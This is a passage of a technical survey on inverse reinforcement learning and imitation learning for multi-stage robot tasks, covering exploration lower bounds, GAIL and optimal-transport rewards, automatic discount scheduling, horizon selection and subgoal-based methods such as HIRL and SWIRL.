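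IRL makes the search harder because the agent trains on candidate rewards, which can be wrong in places that neither the expert nor the agent has visited. Suppose a candidate puts a reward of 1 on the expert's leaf and another reward of 1 on a leaf that neither has visited. The spurious reward adds nothing to either one's return, so it doesn't change the gap $J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$, which the reward player tries to maximise, and the data can't rule it out. If the agent does find that leaf, the next candidate can remove the reward there and put one on a different unexplored leaf.

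Swamy and colleagues used a tree like this to prove a lower bound. In some tasks, standard IRL needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions with the environment, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, to bring its shortfall from the expert below half of the best possible return. Each step in their construction offers $|A|$ branches, and every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. Only one path leads to any reward under the true reward function, so a learner gets 0 even on a path that nearly matches it.

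The learner has to search even though the demonstrations show the path, because the standard loop uses demonstrations only to choose the reward. The policy step then solves a new reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent learns a leaf's reward by visiting it. The bound also covers a version of the loop that trains each policy on the average of all the rewards so far. Several leaves may carry reward under that average, and the reward player may have picked some of them more than once, so the learner still has to visit them all to find out which has the highest reward.

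Wu and colleagues point out that an algorithm still has to search even with a good candidate reward. If the reward is high along the leftmost path and low everywhere else, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has to try the other paths to learn that they have low rewards. The bound applies to algorithms that begin every episode at the root, and Swamy and colleagues avoid it by starting some episodes from states in the demonstrations.

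### How much the worst case says about ordinary tasks

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that standard IRL will be fast, but it doesn't show that a particular task will be slow. Even with only two actions at each of 200 steps, the drawer robot would have about $10^{60}$ possible action sequences. But a great many of those sequences open the drawer, and a robot whose grip slips can usually try again, whereas the tree has few successful sequences and no way to recover from a mistake.

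Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, show that when actions have predictable effects, some algorithm can solve any task within about $T|A|^T/2$ steps, and that for every algorithm there is a task that takes about that long. They count a task as solved once the algorithm has an even chance of returning an optimal policy. For the 20-step binary tree, the bound is about 10.5 million steps, or about twelve days for a robot that acts ten times a second. For a 50-step task with three actions, it is more than $10^{25}$ steps.

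They then measured how long learning takes in practice on 155 tasks from Atari games and two other standard benchmarks, with 3 to 18 available actions per step and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that explores largely at random, found an optimal policy within five million steps on 95 of the tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that random behaviour often carries more information than the worst case suggests. In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average return when followed by random behaviour. This was true of 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO solved but only 24 of the 60 it didn't. They generalise the idea to an *effective horizon*, which combines the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively with the number of random continuations it needs to compare the results.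 Their bounds grow exponentially with the effective horizon, which for most of the 155 tasks was far shorter than $T$.

The binary tree shows why the number of continuations matters. Under the true reward, going left at the first step is better than going right even if the agent acts at random afterwards, because only left can lead to the reward. But the agent would reach it only once in $2^{19}$ tries, or about half a million. A long staged task that gives a reward only at the end can be similar, because an agent acting at random almost never completes every stage. A correct reward for opening the drawer would let such an agent find a reward much earlier.

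The 95 successes probably overstate how well IRL would do, since each of those tasks had a fixed reward and an IRL agent may have to search again whenever the reward changes. Still, the amount of practice IRL needs is often far from exponential. Wu and colleagues ran a standard IRL method on four simulated movement tasks, in rounds of 5,000 steps. It reached 90% of the expert's score on one task after 331 rounds, or about 1.7 million steps, but had not reached that level on the other three when the runs ended. When they added the expert's data to the agent's stored practice, it reached that level on all four tasks in 140 to 299 rounds. None of the four has a chain of stages like the drawer task, so these results provide little evidence about how fast the practice needed grows with each extra stage.

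### An ant that learned two-thirds of a maze

A maze is closer to a multi-stage task, because the agent has to get through the first corridors before it can practise the last ones. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid to walk through mazes to a goal. Hidden disturbances pushed the robots and distorted one of their sensors. The table covers the "causal" versions of the methods, which ignore that sensor, and shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

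| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's steps in successful episodes | 301 | 648 | 976 |
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% |
| Causal BC | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% |

GAIL's success rate, as a percentage of the expert's, fell from 84.6% in the medium ant maze to 13.1% in the large one, and to zero for the humanoid. In the large maze, the ant learned to navigate coherently through only about the first two-thirds of the route. Tagor and colleagues call this a credit-assignment failure. GAIL trained *on-policy*, meaning each update used only new episodes from the current policy, and too few of these were complete traversals to carry reward to the later part of the maze. Each round of training on the ant had 20 episodes, so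 even at the final absolute success rate of 7.3%, a round would contain only one or two complete traversals.

GAIL struggled despite ample practice overall. It trained on 10,000 ant episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, while SQIL and IQ-Learn were limited to two million steps. SQIL and IQ-Learn store old experience and draw half of every training batch from the expert's demonstrations, so their value estimates for the end of the maze improve even while the agent is stuck near the beginning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing data, because SQIL also uses a much simpler reward than GAIL, a fixed 1 for every expert step and 0 for every agent step.

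The exact size of GAIL's drop is uncertain. The researchers repeated the large-maze test with weaker distortion of the sensor. GAIL ignores the sensor, so this should have made no difference, yet its success rate ranged from 7.3% to 25.9%, which they attributed to unstable training. Even its best result was about half of what SQIL and IQ-Learn achieved at the same setting. The humanoid's 0% is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because a humanoid with 21 controlled joints is harder to move than an ant with eight.

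"Credit assignment" may also be too narrow a name for the failure. An agent that seldom finishes the maze has few successes to assign credit for, so exploration is at least part of the problem. Starting the ant two-thirds of the way through the maze would help separate the two problems, but Tagor and colleagues don't report such a test.

### How missing practice spoils the reward

In GAIL, a lack of practice at a stage also affects the reward, because the discriminator has only expert data from that stage and so has little basis for scoring one way of behaving there above another.

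Early in training, this can leave the agent with almost no guidance. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that when the agent behaves very differently from the expert, the discriminator can tell them apart with high confidence, so the agent receives tiny, uninformative rewards. For example, if the discriminator is 99% sure that a step came from the agent, the usual reward $-\log D$ is about 0.01, and at 99.9% it is about 0.001. A slightly better pull on the handle may increase the reward by less than 0.01. Meanwhile, the discriminator may score the unvisited stages highly, so the learned reward starts to resemble the tree, with almost no reward along the way and a high reward somewhere the agent has never been.

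The same paper treats GAIL's higher reward for under-visited behaviour as a way to drive exploration. That helps once the agent occasionally reaches a stage, but before the first visit it has received no reward there to learn from.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a different problem, which starts when the agent first succeeds. Until then, the discriminator can safely classify any successful episode as the expert's. Afterwards, the agent's own successes enter the discriminator's training data as examples of what not to reward. The discriminator then has to rely on quirks of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task, and in the extreme case a successful episode may receive as little reward as a failed one.

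A poor reward in one stage reduces practice in the next. In the four-stage drawer task, suppose a poor reward in the third stage teaches the robot to hold the object over the open drawer instead of letting go, and its success rate in that stage falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Attempts at closing the drawer then fall from 216 to 108 per 1,000 episodes, so the discriminator has half as many examples for learning what good closing looks like.

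## How rewards for later stages block earlier learning, and how changing the discount factor helps

Rewards for a late stage can also stop an agent from learning an earlier one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. They first rewarded the arm only for matching the early part of the expert's demonstration, reaching for the ball and grasping it. The arm soon learned to grasp. When they applied the same method to the whole demonstration, it never learned to grasp. Instead, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

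The first run shows that grasping was not too hard for the arm. In the second run, the rewards for later steps interfered with learning to grasp. Liu and colleagues saw similar failures in many other manipulation tasks. They used the term *progress dependency* for the property that these tasks and the drawer task share: the agent has to learn the earlier behaviours before it can make progress on the later ones.

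The demonstrations in these experiments were videos with no record of the expert's motor commands, so behavioural cloning could not use them directly. The robot had to learn from a reward that compared its own camera images with the expert's.

### Optimal-transport rewards

That reward came from optimal transport, a way of measuring how far apart two collections of points are. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand must move and how far. Optimal transport gives an agent a graded reward even when none of its states overlap with the expert's, a situation in which GAIL's discriminator gives almost no guidance.

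Suppose the agent's episode and the demonstration each have $T$ frames, and $c(o_i, o_j^E)$ is the distance between the agent's frame $i$ and the expert's frame $j$. Liu and colleagues passed both images through a network pretrained on photographs and took the cosine distance between the resulting features. A *transport plan* $\mu$ assigns an amount $\mu(i,j)$ to each pair of frames. Every frame on either side has a total of $1/T$ to give or receive:

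$$\sum_{j} \mu(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}, \qquad \sum_{i} \mu(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}.$$

The optimal plan $\mu^*$ is the one with the lowest total cost, and the reward at step $i$ is

$$r_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} c(o_i, o_j^E)\, \mu^*(i,j).$$

A perfect copy of the demonstration earns 0 at every step, and the total reward falls as the agent's frames look less like the expert's.

According to *Watch and Match* (2022), researchers adopted optimal transport to avoid the shifting rewards of adversarial imitation. Optimal transport only partly solves that problem. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward for one step depends on the rest of the episode, because the transport plan matches all the frames together.

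For example, suppose a demonstration shows the gripper at the drawer handle and then the open drawer, with a distance of $d$ between the two frames. A robot that copies both frames gets 0 for each. Another robot reaches the handle and stays there. Half of its total weight has to go to the open-drawer frame, and if the plan divides this evenly, each of its frames earns $-d/4$. The second robot gets less reward for reaching the handle, even though it did so in the same way as the first, because it didn't then open the drawer.

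The formula also ignores the order of the frames. Suppose the expert waits in one place and then moves to another. As Fu, Zhang and colleagues note, an agent that moves straight away and then comes back spends the same time in each place, so it earns the same total reward. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which visiting the subgoals in reverse earns as much as visiting them in the right order.

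### Why it pays to sweep the ball away

In the basketball task, many of the expert's frames show the gripper carrying the ball towards the basket. The transport plan has to match each of these with frames from the robot's attempt. If the robot never goes near the basket, its frames look quite different and match poorly. But an empty gripper at the basket looks much like one holding a ball there, so a robot that leaves the ball behind can still match those expert frames closely.

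During training, the robot sometimes lifted the ball, but it usually dropped it soon afterwards or failed to carry it to the basket. These episodes earned more reward than sweeping in the first steps but much less later, so the learning algorithm estimated a lower value for lifting the ball than for sweeping it away. The robot then rarely tried to lift it.

For example, in a 100-step episode with invented numbers, sweeping has a cost of 0.5 per step for the first 30 steps, because the expert has the ball and the robot does not, and 0.2 per step after that. Lifting and then dropping the ball has a cost of 0.1 per step for the first 30 steps and 0.6 per step after that. The table leaves out the factor of $1/T$, which scales both rows equally.

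| | Reward per step, steps 1–30 | Reward per step, steps 31–100 | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the ball away | −0.5 | −0.2 | −20.5 | −4.9 |
| Lift it, then drop it | −0.1 | −0.6 | −25.0 | −1.2 |

Sweeping earns 0.4 less reward per step than lifting in the first 30 steps and 0.4 more in the last 70. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted weights of these two parts add up to 26.0 and 37.4, so sweeping has the higher return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they add up to 9.6 and 0.4, so lifting has the higher return. The two returns are equal at a discount factor of about 0.982.

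A robot that carried the ball all the way to the basket, as the expert does, would earn close to 0, which is better than either row at any discount factor. But the robot can't do this yet, and among the things it can do, the reward is higher for the one that doesn't lead to completing the task. This is reward misassignment, and it also means the robot gets less practice at carrying the ball.

Liu and colleagues note that progress dependency is usually not a problem when people design the reward by hand. A handwritten reward for this task would be positive only in states where the gripper holds the ball, so the robot would gain nothing by moving an empty gripper to the basket.

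### Automatic discount scheduling

Their remedy, automatic discount scheduling (ADS), starts training with a low discount factor and raises it as the robot manages to follow more of the demonstration. The algorithm keeps a count $k$ of how many steps the robot can follow. After each episode, it does the following:

1. Compute the optimal-transport rewards for the episode and update the policy with them.
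2. Take the first $k+1$ frames of the episode and find, for each one, the index of the most similar frame among the first $k+1$ frames of a demonstration.
3. Find the longest increasing subsequence of these indices, meaning the longest list that keeps their order, may skip some of them, and always goes up. For the indices 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, one such list is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, so the length is 5.
4. Add 1 to $k$ if this length is nearly as great as the length that two demonstrations would give when compared with each other.
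5. Set the discount factor to $\gamma = \alpha^{1/k}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant.

If $\mathrm{LIS}(\tau, \tau')$ is the length from step 3 for trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$, the test in step 4 is

$$\max_{\tau'} \mathrm{LIS}(\tau, \tau') \;\ge\; \lambda \min_{\tau' \ne \tau''} \mathrm{LIS}(\tau', \tau''),$$

where $\tau$ is the robot's episode, $\tau'$ and $\tau''$ are demonstrations, and all of them stop after $k+1$ steps. The robot only has to match one demonstration, and the standard comes from the two demonstrations that resemble each other least. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the value Liu and colleagues used, if those two give a length of 20, the robot needs 18.

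They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which makes the discount factor 0.85 at $k = 10$, 0.968 at $k = 50$ and 0.984 at $k = 100$. A reward $k$ steps ahead has a weight of $\gamma^k = \alpha$, so in an endless episode the next $k$ steps carry 80% of the total weight. In the invented example, lifting the ball has the higher return until $k$ reaches 90, and by then the robot can follow the demonstration well past the grasp.

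A robot can still learn the later stages with a low discount factor. Each value estimate discounts future rewards from the robot's current state, so a robot that happens to be near the basket still learns from the rewards there. Those rewards have little effect on which action it chooses when it is at the ball.

The procedure has two weaknesses. Step 4 never lowers $k$, so a robot that forgets how to grasp continues with a long horizon. The progress test also uses the same image distance as the reward, so anything the image network fails to detect could distort both. Fu, Zhang and colleagues found such a case in a task where the robot had to put a brown block into a hole. The block was nearly the same colour as the table, and the robot copied the demonstrated arm movement but left the block behind. With ADS, such a robot could earn a good reward and also pass the progress test.

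### Results on nine manipulation tasks

Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pulling a lever, opening a door and pushing a kettle with a stick. The robot had ten demonstrations of each task, none of which included the expert's actions, and received no signal of success or failure during training. They repeated every experiment with eight random seeds and trained for two million frames. They compared ADS with optimal transport with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.99, an adversarial method for videos called GAIfO, and a cloning method that estimates the expert's missing actions.

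According to the paper's abstract, ADS significantly outperformed earlier methods on all nine tasks. But in the results section, ADS had the best final success rate on only seven, and it learned faster on every task except locking a door, which all the methods did badly. The gains were larger on harder tasks with strong progress dependency, such as basketball and lever pulling.

These comparisons don't show whether the robot needs a changing discount factor or just a lower one. The researchers therefore ran optimal transport with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and ADS did better than all of them. ADS also generally did better than two schedules that raised $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 over the first 500,000 or one million frames, regardless of what the robot had learned.

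The discount factor rose unevenly under ADS. It levelled off while the robot was learning to grasp and lift the ball in the basketball task, and while it was learning to fit a ring onto a peg in an assembly task. These are hard stages, where a fixed schedule would raise the discount factor too early. ADS measures progress only by comparing the robot's frames with the expert's, although a curriculum could also use the uncertainty of a learned reward.

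No single value of $\alpha$ was best for every task. Smaller values, which keep the horizon shorter, helped in basketball, where the hard part comes early. Larger values raised the success rate in assembly, where the hard part comes late. The strictness $\lambda$ mattered less, and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 all worked satisfactorily.

Since the robot learned to grasp when it saw only the start of the demonstration, Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, which was to cut the demonstration short and lengthen it over time. They lengthened it either gradually or in steps through four fixed lengths, and tried each method both on a timetable and with the progress test. All four versions did better than plain optimal transport, but none matched ADS. The researchers think this is because a cut removes the later rewards entirely, so if the algorithm underestimates the robot's progress, the robot gets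 no feedback on what to do next and stops improving. With a low discount factor, an underestimate harms learning less.

Two other controls show that the progress measure and the final frame work poorly as rewards by themselves. When the researchers gave a reward of 1 for every frame in the longest increasing subsequence and 0 for the rest, the robot learned poorly, perhaps because this reward can't distinguish a rough match from a close one once the order is right. A reward for resembling the demonstration's last frame also did poorly on the six tasks tested.

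ADS also significantly improved GAIfO, which doesn't use optimal transport, on five of the nine tasks. Changing the image network altered the success rates, but ADS still outperformed plain optimal transport with both alternatives.

### A second test with two demonstrations

Fu, Zhang and colleagues later ran ADS in a harder setting, using code based on the original. The goal moved between episodes, the robot had two demonstrations of each task, and an episode counted as a success only if the robot had solved the task at the last step. The table gives the average success rate over five seeds.

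| Task | Optimal transport, γ = 0.99 | Optimal transport, γ = 0.9 | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0% | 76.6% | 42.2% |
| Stick-push | 0.0% | 48.8% | 20.0% |
| Lever-pull | 15.4% | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| Button-press | 88.8% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| Door-lock | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Door-open | 46.2% | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| Hand-insert | 29.0% | 11.2% | 35.0% |
| Push | 14.2% | 7.0% | 17.2% |
| Window-open | 54.0% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
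| Average | 27.8% | 35.5% | 35.9% |

The first three rows support the account of the basketball failure, since lowering the discount factor alone raised the success rate from 0% to 76.6%. On the other six tasks, the lower value did no better or clearly worse. A fixed short horizon therefore helps on basketball but can hurt on other tasks, which ADS should avoid by lengthening the horizon later.

It did so only in part. ADS did better than the fixed value of 0.9 on those six tasks but worse on the three where a short horizon helps most, and the two averages are almost equal. This conflicts with the original finding that ADS beat every fixed discount factor. The number of demonstrations may explain some of the difference. With ten demonstrations, the progress test sets its standard by the least similar of 45 pairs, and the robot can match any of the ten. With two, there is only one pair and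 fewer chances to match, so the test is stricter and could keep the discount factor low for too long.

The results also varied widely between seeds. On Stick-push, ADS had a mean of 20.0% and a standard deviation of 40.0 points, which is what one run at 100% and four at 0% would produce. If so, ADS got the robot past the first stage in only one of the five runs, and five seeds are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

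Door-lock is a different kind of failure. All three methods stayed near 3%, but the same learning algorithm reached 86.2% when Fu, Zhang and colleagues gave it a true reward of 1 for completing the task. The robot could find the solution, so the optimal-transport reward was probably at fault, and no choice of discount factor fixed it. On basketball, the true reward gave 0% because the robot never reached its first success. Liu and colleagues' remark about handwritten rewards therefore applies to rewards that give credit for the grasp, not to a reward for completion alone.

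Fu, Zhang and colleagues' own method, which matches frames only if they occur at similar times, averaged 61.1%. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) similarly found that rewards without a timing constraint led to little or no progress when the agent gathered its own experience, but often worked well when it trained on a fixed dataset. This difference is consistent with the basketball case, where the reward hindered learning by changing which actions the robot tried.

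### Short horizons when demonstrations are few

A short horizon also has a statistical justification, which applies even if the agent can plan perfectly and has no exploration problem. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied the effect of inferring a reward with a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ lower than the expert's, $\gamma_0$. They call the horizon implied by $\hat\gamma$ the *effective horizon*. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same term for the amount of search a task requires.

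Let $N$ be the number of demonstrated state-action pairs and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward for one step. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the loss from following the learned policy and not the expert's is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

where $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one permitted reward at that discount factor.

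The first term is the error in estimating the reward. It shrinks with more data and grows with $\hat\gamma$, because errors in the reward add up over more steps when the horizon is longer. Raising $\hat\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. The second term is the loss from planning with too short a horizon, and it disappears when $\hat\gamma = \gamma_0$. The best $\hat\gamma$ therefore tends to lie between the extremes, and closer to the expert's value when there is plenty of data.

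Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu emphasise the number of policies that are optimal for some reward. They argue that a longer horizon increases this number, which gives the algorithm more ways to overfit a few demonstrations. They prove that the number never falls as $\hat\gamma$ rises, starting from a single policy at $\hat\gamma = 0$. This result relies on the restrictive assumption that all permitted rewards agree on which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. An IRL algorithm that can reward any action can assign a reward of 1 to the actions of any chosen policy and 0 to all others. That makes the chosen policy optimal at every discount factor, including 0, so a longer horizon doesn't increase the number of such policies. The factor $1/(1-\hat\gamma)^2$ still grows with the horizon, so the trade-off remains, but the overfitting explanation is less secure than the bound as a whole.

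The bound is also too loose to pick a discount factor. If $\gamma_0$ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than $100R_{\max}$, and at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$ the second term alone allows a loss of $90R_{\max}$. So the researchers choose $\hat\gamma$ by cross-validation instead:

1. Set aside 20% of the expert's state-action pairs.
2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and $\gamma_0$.
3. For each one, infer a reward from the remaining 80% of the data and compute the best policy for that reward.
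4. Keep the discount factor whose policy disagrees with the expert in the fewest of the held-out states.

They tested this with Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and with maximum entropy IRL. For maximum entropy IRL, they varied the length of the horizon instead of the discount factor. Two of the four grid tasks had rewards only at a few goals, and the other two had rewards that depended on nearby objects. The expert's discount factor was 0.99, and they generated ten random environments for each task.

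In every task, and with every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the expert's. With few demonstrations, the number of states where the learned policy chose a wrong action fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. Policies learned with discount factors chosen by cross-validation were clearly better than those learned with the expert's own discount factor, and nearly as good as those of an oracle that could use all the expert data and check its policy in every state.

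The best discount factor started high, dropped as the number of demonstrations grew, and then rose again. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu suggest that with very few demonstrations, the long horizon from a high discount factor helps the algorithm infer actions for states the expert never visited, and this benefit outweighs the overfitting. With a moderate amount of data, overfitting matters more, and with a lot of data it fades. When the demonstrations covered most of the grid, the linear-programming method also did well with very low discount factors, since it could copy the expert's action in each state.

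It is uncertain how far these results carry over to staged tasks. In a grid, the algorithm knows exactly where each action leads, and the researchers made every state reachable from every other. They also counted all wrong actions equally. In the drawer task, a wrong action in the one state where the gripper should close on the handle would add only 1 to the count but ruin the whole episode.

The two arguments for a short horizon also lead to different procedures. ADS keeps the horizon short only until the robot can follow the early steps, so that later rewards do not mislead it before then. Under the statistical argument, the horizon stays short unless more demonstrations justify changing it.

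### Experts who plan over different horizons

Cross-validation picks the learner's discount factor, but the expert's own discount factor may also be unknown and can differ between experts. Suppose a reward of 1 is five steps away and a reward of 10 is fifty steps away. An expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ values them at 0.59 and 0.05 and takes the smaller reward, while an expert with $\gamma = 0.99$ values them at 0.95 and 6.05 and goes for the larger one. An algorithm that assumed the same discount factor for both experts might infer that the first cares little about the larger reward.

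Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, infer one reward shared by all the experts and a separate discount factor for each. One of their examples is taking intensive-care patients off ventilators, which some doctors do more aggressively than others. They attribute this to a shorter planning horizon rather than a different goal.

Treating the discount factors as extra unknowns in an existing method doesn't work well. In linear-programming IRL, the best solution may give two experts the same discount factor, and then no reward can explain why they behave differently. Yao and colleagues' first algorithm prevents this. For each proposed set of discount factors, it finds the states in which a reward could make each expert's action strictly better than the alternatives. It then chooses the reward that maximizes the smallest of these advantages.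 An outer search proposes new discount factors based on how well the earlier ones did.

The second algorithm extends maximum entropy IRL and requires the learned policy for each expert to match that expert's discounted feature totals. The usual shortcut is to choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. This can fail when the discount factors are unknown, because the most likely solution may not reproduce the experts' behaviour. The algorithm therefore checks whether one reward can reproduce all the experts' behaviour under each proposed set of discount factors.

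More experts make the answer less ambiguous, because each one adds one unknown per state but also one equation for every action in every state. Yao and colleagues tried discount factors at intervals of 0.01 in three small test problems with three experts each, and found a reward that fitted the demonstrations only for the true combination. When they removed one expert from the simplest problem, they found a reward that fitted perfectly for every combination, but about 40% of those rewards worked poorly on new tasks. A reward can therefore explain the demonstrations completely and still be wrong because the algorithm assumed the wrong horizon.

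In practice, the algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values. For the simplest problem, the first algorithm estimated them at about 0, 0.35 and 1. The rewards it learned still transferred well to similar tasks, with average errors below 0.04 in all three problems. The second algorithm had an error of 0.21 on the simplest problem because it got the reward of one state wrong. These problems were tiny, and the experts planned perfectly, unlike a person operating a robot arm.

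### When an early action matters much later

A short horizon does harm when an early action has consequences that only appear much later. Suppose the robot has opened the drawer halfway. It can stop there, or it can keep pulling for five more steps with an extra penalty of 0.1 per step. If it stops, then 60 steps later the object won't fit in the drawer, and the robot will receive a penalty of 0.4 per step for 50 steps.

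At $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra pulling lowers the return by 0.49 but avoids a later loss of 8.65, so the robot should open the drawer fully. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the pulling lowers the return by 0.41 and avoids a later loss of less than 0.01, so a robot that maximises its return leaves the drawer half open. More practice wouldn't change this, because the robot could predict the later failure perfectly and still give it almost no weight.

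ADS can correct the mistake if its discount factor rises far enough. With $\alpha = 0.2$, opening the drawer fully becomes the better choice once $k$ reaches 34, though the robot must then unlearn a habit it has practised since the start of training. If $k$ stalls at 20, the discount factor stays at about 0.923 and the robot keeps leaving the drawer half open. The low discount factor reduces the effect of misleading rewards from later stages, but it also reduces the effect of useful ones, and ADS cannot distinguish between them.

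How much the robot loses also depends on how the reward is defined. With a reward shaped by the best obtainable return, as in Klassen's slides, the robot would receive a reward as soon as it fully opened the drawer. The optimal-transport reward depends on how similar the images look, so if a half-open drawer looks much like a fully open one, the robot loses little reward by opening it only halfway, until the object fails to fit.

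## Dividing demonstrations into subgoals with their own rewards

An alternative to lowering the discount factor is to divide the task at its subgoals and give each stage a *local reward*, which applies only during that stage. In the drawer task, the first local reward might grow as the drawer opens, the second as the object gets closer to the inside of the drawer, and the third as the drawer closes. A robot that never touches the drawer gets no reward for the drawer being shut, because the closing reward doesn't apply until the object is inside.

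Local rewards change how reward is assigned, but they also make exploration easier because the robot always has a target nearby. Comparing methods with and without subgoals usually measures both effects together.

The method must also decide where one stage ends and the next begins. HIRL and its successor SWIRL place these boundaries at changes in the expert's motion, HI-IRL relies on a person to mark them, and CSIRL places them at the point in a demonstration where the current agent's value estimates start to disagree.

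### Finding subgoals in the expert's motion

When a gripper touches a handle, or a car switches from driving forward to reversing, the relation between one state and the next usually changes. HIRL, the method of Krishnan and colleagues, describes this relation with a set of linear rules,

$$x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ lists the features of the scene at step $t$, $w_t$ is random noise, and the matrix $A_i$ stays the same until the motion changes. The algorithm doesn't have to estimate the matrices. It only has to find the times at which one rule replaces another, which takes much less data. It works as follows:

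1. Slide a short window along each demonstration and sort the windows into clusters of similar motion.
2. Mark a transition wherever two neighbouring windows fall into different clusters.
3. Pool the transitions from all the demonstrations and cluster them by state and time. Each cluster becomes a subgoal region.
4. Add to the state a vector $v$ with one entry per subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches that subgoal, but only if the entry before it is already 1.
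5. Run maximum entropy IRL on the enlarged state, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_t \theta_f^\top f(s_t,a_t) + \theta_s^\top v_t\Big).$$

The vector $v$ matters because an agent's position doesn't always show how much of the task it has completed. Krishnan and colleagues built a grid with a goal on each side of a narrow passage, where the second goal gave a reward only after the agent had visited the first. The correct direction in the passage depends on whether the agent has already visited the first goal, and an agent that observed only its position failed to learn the task. Storing the agent's whole history would also solve this, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, while $v$ adds only one entry per subgoal.

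The noisy parking task allowed the car 200 steps. HIRL found two intermediate subgoals in the five demonstrations, one for positioning the car and one for turning it to the right angle before reversing. An agent trained on the resulting reward reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer steps than an agent trained on ordinary maximum entropy IRL. HIRL's advantage was larger when the gap between the parked cars was smaller.

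The difference was much greater when the researchers hid the car's speed from the agent. The car can pass through the same position and angle while pulling up and while backing in, so position and angle alone don't determine which action to take. After 2,000 episodes, the agent with HIRL parked successfully 86% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the baseline without subgoals. The next table gives each method's highest average reward during training, where 1 means the car always parks, and the area under its learning curve, which is larger when learning is faster.

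| Method, with speed hidden | Best average reward | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the task's own reward | 0.311 | 27.4 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.444 | 33.1 |
| Subgoals with a reward at the end of each segment | 0.934 | 123.1 |
| HIRL | 0.958 | 333.9 |

The third method divides the task the same way HIRL does but doesn't use IRL, and its best result is almost as good as HIRL's. Dividing the task therefore accounts for most of the improvement in the final policy, while the learned reward mainly speeds up training.

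Subgoals can also slow learning down. Krishnan and colleagues built a counterexample, a maze with only one route to the exit. Ordinary IRL already revealed that route, so the extra segments didn't help, and HIRL took 60% longer to converge.

In HIRL's formula, the feature weights $\theta_f$ are the same in every stage. Completing a subgoal adds a fixed amount to the reward for each later step, but it doesn't change what the agent earns for approaching the handle. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, went further and learned a separate reward function for each segment. The simplest version penalises distance from the centre $\mu_i$ of the next subgoal region:

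$$R_i(s) = -(s-\mu_i)^\top C_i\,(s-\mu_i).$$

The matrix $C_i$ gives more weight to features that varied little in that segment of the demonstrations. If the expert always approaches the handle at the same height but from different sides, the reward penalizes being at the wrong height more than being on the wrong side. This version needs only the expert's states, so it can also learn from demonstrations without recorded actions.

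A test on a surgical robot helps separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of the local rewards. The robot had to reach for a piece of gauze, grasp it, lift it and pull it flat, and SWIRL found these four segments in 15 demonstrations. The score measured how uneven the gauze was over the whole task, with values closer to zero being better. Cloning the whole demonstrations scored −7,591, and cloning each segment separately scored −3,516. Adding the local rewards and 100 practice episodes improved this only to −3,110, so about nine-tenths of the gain came from dividing the task. When SWIRL started without the cloned policies, the robot completed only the first two steps within 100 episodes, even with the local rewards.

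### Subgoals that a person marks

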